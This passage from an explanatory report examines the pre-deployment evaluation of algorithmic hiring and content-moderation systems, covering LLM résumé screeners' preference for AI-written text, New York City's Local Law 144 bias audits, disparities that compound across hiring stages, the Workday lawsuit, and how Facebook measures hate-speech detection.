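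Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect a shortlist. Each pool held two résumés from each of five people, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the evaluating model. The model then shortlisted four of the ten. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The advantage could be smaller in a real pool, where applicants differ more and rarely compete against another version of their own résumé. It would also shrink if nearly everyone used AI, though the few who didn't would be at a disadvantage.

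The researchers tried two remedies. They told the evaluating model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. They also tried a majority vote among that model and two much smaller models that showed little preference for their own writing.

| Evaluating model | Preference with no remedy | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 points | 30 | 23 |
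| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 | 29 |

The vote worked better, but it lets two weak models outvote a strong one, and a weak model may have little preference only because it can't tell good summaries from bad. An employer would need to check that the panel still picked good candidates. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones need new tests. Testing them only on old human-written résumés would not reveal a preference for AI text.

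### Who applies when AI does the assessing

An assessment tool can also change who applies. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited all 726 people who expressed interest to answer five written interview questions. They told some applicants that AI would evaluate the answers and others that a hiring team would, but otherwise treated them the same.

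With a human team evaluating applicants, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the application. With AI evaluating them, completion rose by about 18 percentage points among women and fell by about 13 among men. Women made up 29% of those who finished with AI and 22% with the human team, though this difference could be due to chance. In a separate survey of tech workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may partly explain why more of them completed the application with AI.

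The women had some grounds for this. In a second experiment, 507 people from the tech industry, most of them with hiring experience, rated the applicants out of 100. When they could see first names, they scored women about three points lower than men on average. When they also saw the AI's scores, which were similar for both sexes, the gap fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

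A larger experiment casts doubt on how general the effect on applicants is. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,296 applicants for three kinds of tech job. Some only had to confirm that they were still interested, and 85% did so. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part. Of those asked to record answers for later assessment, only 40% did. That rate differed by only three percentage points between applicants who would be assessed by AI and those who would be assessed by people, and the difference was not statistically significant. Men and women responded similarly to the choice of assessor. Recording answers is more demanding than typing them, so the format may have mattered more to applicants than the assessor. Attitudes to AI may also have changed between the two experiments.

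The recorded interviews deterred strong, interested applicants as well as weak or half-hearted ones. Among people whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% continued when they only had to confirm their interest, but only 44% did when they had to record an interview. Women were also about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recording. In a follow-up experiment with 606 people, those who imagined a recorded interview thought the process was less fair and expected the employer to have invited more competitors. An employer that had validated its scoring on earlier applicants would therefore be using it on a different pool, one missing many of the best candidates.

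### Tests that could have warned employers

The first test needs applications written with current tools. An employer could recruit workers whose past performance it knows, give a random half of them the latest writing tools, and ask everyone to apply for the same sample jobs. If the screening model separates good workers from weak ones only in the half without the tools, its signal will disappear as applicants adopt them. The employer could then give tailoring less weight, as the adapted rules did for texting in Kenya, or drop it. Including human and AI versions of the same résumé would also show whether the model scores AI writing higher.

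Real people should write the test applications, because people use the tools differently. On Freelancer.com, workers sent more than three-quarters of AI-written proposals within a minute of generating them. Those who spent longer were more likely to get the job, although Cui and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal. If time spent editing still reflects care, testing only machine-written proposals would make proposals look less informative than they are. The employer would also have to repeat the test, since average tailoring scores kept rising after the platform introduced its tool.

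To learn whether an assessment drives people away, the employer could describe it to a random group of applicants and compare how many of them continue with how many of the other applicants do. A bias audit that looks only at completed applications would miss those who left.

It is also essential to check a model against job performance. Recruiters can be slow to notice that a signal has failed, so checking whether the model agrees with their choices, as many employers might, can miss the failure. In 2024, employers on Freelancer.com still treated a more tailored proposal as worth $15, although tailoring no longer predicted that a job would be completed with a five-star rating. A model trained to imitate those employers would also have learned to favor tailored proposals.

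Avery and colleagues' 2026 study came closer to measuring how well applicants do the job by looking them up on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's interview scores were generally at least twice as good as human recruiters' scores at predicting who had found a new job or held a senior one. However, finding a job doesn't show that someone does it well. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the same interview platform, so the AI's scores may partly predict which applicants will score highly on similar software elsewhere.

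Performance records have the same selective-labels problem as a lender's records, because they cover only the applicants who were hired. Hiring a few applicants at random would help. A platform with short jobs can quickly check whether tailored applications still predict good work. Judging by the precision of Galdin and Silbert's estimates, 300 to 600 completed jobs would usually be enough to distinguish the old link between tailoring and good work from no link, and their sample gained about 400 completed jobs a month in 2024. A company that hires ten programmers a year would have to pool its records with other employers or rely on the test applications.

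## New York City's hiring audits and disparities that build up across decisions

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of any automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers can pool their hiring records for the audit. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. Each audit covers a single tool, but most applicants must pass several stages and apply to several employers, so a tool's audit results can look acceptable even when far fewer people from one group end up with jobs.

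### What the audit measures

An independent auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then calculates an *impact ratio* for each group, much as Upstart's monitor did with approval rates, except that the comparison group is always the one selected most often.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 42.5% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, although other discrimination laws still apply.

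Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The city's rules require audits of these tools to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews about 6% of the higher-scoring group and 4% of the other, a ratio of 0.66.

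The auditor should normally use records of the tool's real use. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers, even if they hire for dissimilar jobs, as long as it contributed some of its own records or is using the tool for the first time. A first-time user's audit can therefore be based on other companies' applicants, who may differ greatly from its own.

Pooling can also hide a problem at one employer. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women at one company, a ratio of 0.70, and 50% of both at the others. If that company supplies a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women in the pooled data, the pooled ratio is 0.97.

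When there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they are not allowed to guess an applicant's sex or race. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

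The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether the people selected do the job well. The law also doesn't apply when an employer uses a tool only to search a résumé bank or invite applications. A tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations.

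### Few audits, and mostly favourable ones

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. They verified audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posted no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might be withholding the results. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

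The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Employers had left out a further 20% of ratios under the 2% rule. The published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general, although nobody can tell by how much. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

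More audits have appeared since. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits by early November 2024, but had great difficulty locating them and extracting the figures.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has promised to adopt most of the review's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but each would still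 measure one tool at one stage.

### How stages multiply

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs and must pass a résumé screen, an online test and an interview. At each stage, 50% of group A's remaining applicants pass, compared with 42.5% of group B's.

| People remaining | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the résumé screen | 500 | 425 | 0.85 |
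| After the online test | 250 | 181 | 0.72 |
| After the interview | 125 | 77 | 0.61 |

Each stage would pass an audit based on the four-fifths rule, but group B's hiring rate is 61% of group A's. For the overall ratio to reach 0.8, each of the three stages would need a ratio of about 0.93. Errors build up in a similar way when an AI agent works through a long task.

In general, the chance that a member of group g is hired after K stages is

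$$P(\text{hired}\mid g)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{pass stage }k \mid g,\ \text{passed all earlier stages}).$$

Multiplying ratios from separate audits can exaggerate the final disparity, because the result is exact only if each rate covers the people who reached that stage. Suppose an employer buys two résumé screens, tests each on all its applicants, and finds a ratio of 0.85 both times. If the screens use the same criteria, everybody who passes the first also passes the second, and the final ratio is 0.85 rather than the 0.72 that multiplying gives.

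Later stages can also offset disparities from earlier ones. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 applicants, and 30 in each group would pass an interview that treats the groups equally. A résumé screen passes 50 people from group A and 40 from group B, including all 30 from each group who would pass the interview. The interview then selects those 30, so 60% of group A's remaining candidates pass it and 75% of group B's. Group B's pass rate on the screen was 0.8 times group A's, but the groups are hired at the same rate because the extra people rejected from group B would have failed the interview anyway.

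If the 40 people from group B include only 24 strong candidates, the same interview passes 60% of both groups. The interview's own ratio is 1, but the final ratio stays at 0.8 because even a fair interview can't bring back good candidates whom the screen has already removed. An auditor can distinguish these two situations only by letting some rejected applicants through to the interview, as Monedo did with its random loans.

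### What a shared vendor does

When people apply to several employers, separate decisions can make a disparity smaller. If ten employers each reject half of applicants independently, only one applicant in 1,024 is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same screen with the same settings, they all reject the same half. Each employer's selection rate is 50% in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would not reveal the difference.

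When employers share a screening tool, gaps between groups also persist. Suppose each employer selects 50% of group A and 42.5% of group B. With ten independent screens, 99.9% of group A and 99.6% of group B pass at least one, so the gap almost disappears. If all ten employers share one screen, the pass rates remain 50% and 42.5%.

Real employers fall between these extremes. If five of the ten share a screen and the others decide independently, one person in 64 is rejected by all ten. Some agreement is legitimate, since most employers would turn down a surgeon without a medical degree. The danger is that a mistake or quirk repeats across employers. A model that favours AI-written applications, for instance, could put people who write their own at a disadvantage wherever they apply.

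*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measured this by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For the ten employers with one screen, this ratio would be 512. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made models fail more of the same people. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss much of it. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

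Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*, examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. They found some cases that every system got wrong. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. A vendor can therefore make its system more accurate without helping the people whom every system misclassifies.

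Employers may not avoid the problem by using different vendors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study included a résumé-screening task, but neither it nor the two earlier studies followed real applicants from one employer to the next.

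### The case against Workday

A lawsuit against Workday may provide some of that evidence. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's recruiting software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, partly because the tools learn from employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

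No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of *disparate impact*, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for people with similar age claims to join the case. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. She also allowed a claim that the tools infer disability from signs such as employment gaps, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The June ruling did not decide the merits of the case, but it treated Workday as potentially liable in its own right for work it does on employers' behalf, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.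 Local Law 144, by contrast, places its duties on employers, not the vendor.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this in November and also asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

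Mobley's rejections alone can't show whether the software was responsible. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. If they sought more competitive jobs and had a 2% chance each time, about one in eight would get none. With so many applicants, some will have long runs of rejections even without discrimination or shared screening.

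Workday's strongest argument is that the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because most applications fail at any employer, and people who joined the lawsuit are likely to have had unusually many rejections. A better test would compare success rates for older and younger applicants at both sets of employers, ideally before and after the feature was enabled. The records exchanged in the case contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age.

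### When people see a fairer ranking

Recruiters may ignore a tool's ranking, follow it or add their own preferences. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested what happens when people choose from a ranking designed to be fair. They recruited 1,079 online workers to act as employers and showed them real profiles from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women. Participants chose four people, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: helping someone move house, staffing an event and shopping.

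Some participants saw TaskRabbit's original ranking, which put most of the women near the bottom. Others saw a random order or a "fair" ranking that always put women second, fourth and sixth. The researchers replaced the names to remove signs of race and showed all ten people on one page. A test of the fair ranking alone would give the same result for all three jobs, because the women's positions never changed.

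| Share of choices that went to women | First choice, original ranking | First choice, fair ranking | All four choices, original ranking | All four choices, fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

The fair ranking had a large effect on first choices but a much smaller one on the full set of four. It mainly moved women up among the people participants would have chosen anyway. The disparity in hiring therefore depends heavily on the number of openings. For moving jobs under the original ranking, the women's impact ratio is 0.71 if employers hire all four choices, but 0.27 if they hire only the first. Random order achieved between half and two-thirds of the fair ranking's gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from discarding the original order.

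Women's profiles also limited how much the fair ranking helped them. In one list, the women had completed an average of 63 tasks and the men 306. Moving these women up raised their share of the four choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another list, the women had similar profiles to the men but started in the last three places, and their share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the third, women had strong profiles and already received almost half the choices for event staffing, and the fair ranking slightly lowered their share.

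Participants also preferred men for moving jobs and women for event staffing. The ranking could make women more visible, but it couldn't remove the preference for men in moving jobs. The researchers swapped the gender labels for some participants, so that the same three profiles were labelled male and appeared alongside seven women. Under the original ranking, these profiles received 26.2% of choices for moving jobs when labelled male and 23.3% when labelled female. For event staffing, they received 25.4% when labelled male and 29.9% when labelled female.

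In a sample of 100 of the participants' written explanations, about one in eight described deliberately balancing men and women. People who do this may pick a woman wherever she appears on the list, which leaves less for the ranking to correct. A few favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another, so an audit of either job alone would record bias.

The experiment used online workers rather than professional recruiters, and they chose from ten profiles without actually hiring anyone. A ranking might matter more when recruiters have hundreds of applicants and read only the first page. The experiment is more useful as a design for a pre-deployment evaluation. An employer could show its own recruiters several rankings of the same candidates and count whom they choose for each type of job.

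### Following applicants to hire and across employers

A better audit would keep one record for each applicant, showing every tool that scored them, every stage they passed and whether they were hired. The auditor could then report the impact ratio for hiring alongside the ratio at each stage, and identify the stages where disparities appear. Audits like those Local Law 144 requires start with the applicants a tool has assessed, so they can miss people screened out earlier by a knockout question.

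Tracking applicants through to hiring leaves fewer cases to count. In the three-stage example, with 1,000 applicants in each group, 125 hires from group A and 77 from group B are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. With 100 applicants in each group, there would be about 12 and 8 hires, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Smaller employers would need to combine several years of records or pool their records with other employers. Those that pooled would also need to publish their own figures beside the total, so that the pooled ratio didn't hide a bad ratio at one employer.

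An auditor studying the effect of a shared vendor must also be able to recognise the same person at different employers. The audit would count how many people applied to, for example, ten employers that use the same tool and were rejected by all ten, then compare this with the results for applicants of similar experience at employers that don't use it. A vendor that hosts applications for many employers could most easily assemble these records, but a list of everywhere a person has applied is sensitive, particularly if their current employer could see it. An independent auditor could replace names with codes, keep the linked file away from employers and publish only totals. The auditor might still have to leave very small groups out of the published tables, because a count of one or two can identify somebody.

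Missing demographic data is harder to fix. Many applicants decline to give their race or sex, and employers may never ask for age or disability. Auditors in lending often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which New York City forbids in its hiring audits. The ban protects people from being labelled wrongly, which also tends to hide disparities. If an auditor mistakenly assigned 20% of each of two equally large groups to the other, a true ratio of 0.85 would appear as about 0.91. Asking applicants directly is more accurate if recruiters can't see the answers and enough people give them.

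An auditor can avoid using applicants' personal data by sending many employers fictitious applications that are identical except for a detail that suggests age, such as graduation year. This would show whether every employer using a tool turns away the same kind of applicant. Because the fictitious candidates can't attend interviews, the test can measure callbacks but not who is hired.

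## Facebook's hate-speech detection and the harmful posts people still saw

In November 2020 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found about 95% before any user complained. Less than a year later, leaked documents showed that Facebook employees thought the company removed less than 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be right, because the first counts only posts that Facebook removed. Hiring audits in New York can similarly leave out people whom an earlier stage rejected.

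### Five figures that are easy to confuse

Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, uses *classifiers*, models that score posts by how likely they are to break its rules. Before launching a classifier, a platform tests it on posts that reviewers have already labelled and calculates its precision and recall. The other three figures in the table describe what happens on the platform.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
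|---|---|---|
| Precision | Flagged posts that are hateful | All flagged posts |
| Recall | Hateful posts that the classifier flags | All hateful posts in the test |
| Proactive rate | Removed posts that software found before a user reported them | All removed posts |
| Removal rate | Hateful posts that the platform removes | All hateful posts on the platform |
| Prevalence | Views of hateful posts | All views of any content |

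Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts. The platform removes 4,000 of them, and its software found 3,880 of those before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, but the removal rate is 4%. If the other 96,000 posts get 50 views each and users view 9.6 billion items in total, prevalence is 0.05%.

The proactive rate can rise while the platform removes less hate speech. If reviewers stop acting on 80 of the 120 user reports that led to a removal, the proactive rate rises to 99% and the removal rate falls slightly. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that something similar happened at Facebook in about 2019. The company cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech, which made its software look more successful in the published figures.

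A classifier's precision, the share of the posts it flags that are hateful, depends on how common hateful posts are. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless ones. If half the posts in the test are hateful, its precision is 99%. If one post in 1,000 is hateful, as might be true on a real platform, its precision is only 7%, because there are many more harmless posts to flag by mistake. The platform can restore precision by removing only the posts with the highest scores, but it will miss many more hateful ones.

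### The internal estimates

In mid-2019, a senior Facebook engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of hate-speech views on the platform. The engineer thought it would be very hard to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. Fox Business reports that another team's estimate in March 2021 put the share at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

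Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave these documents to the US financial regulator and the press. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a passage from them about the usual method, which was to label 100,000 posts, train a classifier and delete posts automatically at 95% precision. The passage's author thought this was "just never going to make much of a dent".

The passages Kissane quotes describe the 2% and 3–5% as shares of hateful *posts*, whereas the *Journal* describes them as shares of *views*. The difference could matter a lot, because a few posts can attract most of the views. If the estimates are of views, they may also undercount Facebook's fastest removals, since a post deleted before anyone sees it has no views. Kissane acknowledges that the public has seen only excerpts, which Haugen's side chose because they contradicted the company's statements. Still, several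 internal estimates were 5% or less, and Meta did not give a higher figure in its public reply.

### Meta's case for prevalence

*Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) gave Facebook's first figure for the prevalence of hate speech. The company sampled content views, and reviewers in different languages and regions labelled the content. Hate speech made up 0.10–0.11% of views between July and September 2020. The proactive rate, which is the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before users reported it, had risen from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95%.

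Journalists had trouble interpreting these measures. Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020) wrongly described prevalence as a comparison of what Facebook misses with what it removes. That comparison would have produced a far larger number.

After the leak, Rosen (2021) argued in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the critics were wrong to focus on removals. Facebook removed a post automatically only when it was very confident, partly to avoid deleting posts by people describing or condemning the abuse they had suffered. When it was less sure, it could show the post to fewer people. Prevalence reflects both measures, and it had fallen to about 0.05%. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate, by then over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

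Although prevalence is the better measure of what users see, it is a poor measure of how well the classifier works. Rosen credited improved AI with a significant portion of the fall, but if the internal estimates were right, AI could hardly have achieved this through removals alone. In the invented example, putting all 4,000 removed posts back would raise prevalence only from 0.050% to 0.052%, unless those posts were unusually popular. AI may still have helped by identifying posts to show less often. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, also credited changes to the News Feed, users' main list of posts. People may also have changed what they posted.

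Users can also see a lot of hate speech even when its average prevalence is low. Fortune (2020) reported that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had calculated from the 2020 figure that users might see hate speech as many as 10 billion times a week. Haugen told a committee of the UK Parliament that Facebook was bad at detecting hate and that exposure could be concentrated in a small part of the population. If everyone viewed the same amount of content but 5% of users saw all the hate speech, a prevalence of 0.05% would mean that those users saw it in 1 out of every 100 views.

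### How missed posts stay missing

Facebook's software helps decide which posts reviewers look at first, based on how fast a post is spreading, how severe it is and how likely it is to break the rules. This is a sensible way to limit harm. But if a platform also uses those reviewers' decisions to train and test its next classifier, it has the same selective-labels problem as the lenders, because it gets no labels for hateful posts that neither software nor users flagged.

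Suppose 600 of 1,000 hateful posts contain familiar slurs and 400 use coded terms. The software flags 90% of the posts with slurs (540) and 5% of the coded ones (20). Reviewers confirm all 560, and the platform uses such posts to train and test a new version. If the new version flags each kind of post at the same rate as the old one, it will catch about 487 of 560 test posts, a recall of 87%, but only 560 of all 1,000 hateful posts, a recall of 56%.

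If coded terms then spread to 700 of every 1,000 hateful posts, true recall would drop to about 31%. Measured recall on a new test built the same way would still be 80%, because the posts that the classifier handles worst have almost no effect on its score.

User reports can bring in some of the missing posts. But Kantor notes that people also report posts they merely dislike, such as those from fans of a rival team, and that people in some places may not know they can report anything. Facebook's random sample of views includes posts that nobody flagged, but at a prevalence of 0.05%, only about 50 of every 100,000 views would be of hate speech. Those 50 views are enough to reveal a blind spot but probably too few to train a classifier to fix it.

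### Altered spellings

Users can also deliberately post in ways that moderation systems miss. Instagram, which Meta also owns, banned searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and documented altered hashtags in communities that promoted eating disorders. The title of their paper, *Thyghgapp*, is one such respelling of "thigh gap".

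Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, analysed more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that such spellings became more frequent over time. It is hard to keep a list of banned words up to date with these variants. "Anorexia" has 434 possible spellings that differ by replacing, adding or dropping one letter, and a platform that blocked all of them would still miss the title's #anarexyia, which differs by two changes.

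Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive spelling also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so some of it might have appeared without any bans. Both studies concern hashtags and search bans, so they don't show how often people get past a classifier that reads whole posts.

A platform could measure that before launch. It could take hateful posts that its classifier already catches, pay people who know the relevant slang to reword them in ways readers would still understand, and count how many of the new versions the classifier flags. This would resemble the pilot in Kenya, where participants saw the scoring rule and tried to beat it. The platform would need to repeat the test because new terms keep appearing.

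### When deletion improves behaviour

Users may also respond to moderation by following the rules. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments that American adults wrote in English in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. The classifier scored each comment between 0 and 1 for violence and incitement, not hate speech. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone using the default settings. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author.

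Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost alike, so comparing what happens after each is close to a randomised experiment. The comparison needs one correction, because user reports and other systems also affect which comments Facebook deletes. If Y is the number of later violations, the effect of a deletion is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{just above}]-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{just below}]}{P(\text{deleted}\mid \text{just above})-P(\text{deleted}\mid \text{just below})}.$$

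Suppose the chance of deletion jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, while later violations fall from 0.23 per user to 0.17. The effect of deletion is then the 0.06 drop in violations divided by the 0.5 rise in the chance of deletion, or 0.12 fewer violations.

The "short threads" had no more than 20 comments before the deletion, and the users had not recently broken the rules.

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
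|---|---|---|
| Later violations in short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| User's violations in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| User's comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |

Violations fell proportionally more than comments did, so the drop was not just from people writing less. Over 28 days, deletion still reduced a user's violations by about 0.19 but no longer had a clear effect on how much the user posted. Neither hiding comments nor deleting them in longer threads had a detectable effect on behaviour.

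One weakness is that a "violation" here means a comment that Facebook later hid or deleted, so a user who switched to wording that the software missed would count as having reformed. But such evasion can't easily explain the improvement among other people in short threads. Even excluding the original author's comments, each deletion prevented about 0.88 violations, and Facebook gave the other participants no sign that it had deleted anything. It seems more likely that removing a violent comment kept the conversation from getting worse.

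A test on stored comments would miss this benefit, because it counts only the comment the classifier removes. The benefit may be smaller for hate speech or at other thresholds. The study mostly compared deletion with hiding, so deletion might have a larger effect when compared with doing nothing.

### Meta's changes in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove less content. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It switched off some error-prone automated systems, required more confidence before removing a post, and began relying more on user reports for less severe violations.

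Meta also changed what counts as a violation. Its revised policy on "hateful conduct" lets users call gay people "mentally ill" and immigrants "trash", 404 Media reports. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It had acted on 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020. The counts alone don't show how much of the drop came from weaker enforcement, narrower rules or changes in what people posted.

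A narrower definition can also hide an increase in prevalence. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 views are of hate speech, and new rules permit the content in three of them. Measured prevalence drops to 7. If views of all such content then rise by 40%, the measured figure rises to 9.8, slightly below the original 10, whereas it would have reached 14 under the old definition.

Changes in labelling cause similar problems even when the rules stay the same. Meta has published a series of prevalence figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook, a separate category from hateful conduct, in its reports for early 2025, its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

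| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better reviewer training and new review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further increase that spring to the efforts to reduce mistakes. The figure roughly tripled in 18 months, but some of the rise came from reviewers labelling more of the same content as violating. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave the same reason for an earlier rise. Meta could separate the effect of labelling changes from a real increase in views of violating content by having newly trained reviewers relabel an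 old sample of views.

Meta says the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, but an outside study found a sharp rise in one part of Facebook. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected nearly 8 million comments on US lawmakers' posts from the six months before and after the policy change and used an AI system to label them under Meta's current rules. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

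Applying the same rules to both periods removes the effect of the new definition. But the figures are counts rather than rates, so part of the increase could come from lawmakers receiving more comments. Political events may also have made the comments angrier. The AI system surely mislabelled some comments in both periods, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise. Meta's claim could still be true, since comments on lawmakers' posts are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook.

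The new policy depends more on users to report hateful posts, so Meta's response to those reports matters. According to Israel National News, the ADL reported 253 Instagram items in early 2026 that it considered extremist or hateful, and Meta left 93% of them up. The ADL picked the items itself, and some may have been within Meta's rules, so the result doesn't show how Meta handles reports in general.

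Meta now also publishes its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) reported precision above 90% on Facebook, and it averaged about 91% at the end of June 2026. About one removal in 11 was therefore still a mistake, at best a modest improvement on the one or two in ten of December 2024. Meta had reported a much larger improvement in the United States, where it said it had cut mistakes by more than 75% by mid-2025. The two figures cover different places, but they could also differ because removing fewer posts reduces the number of mistakes even if precision stays the same.

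### Random sampling of views

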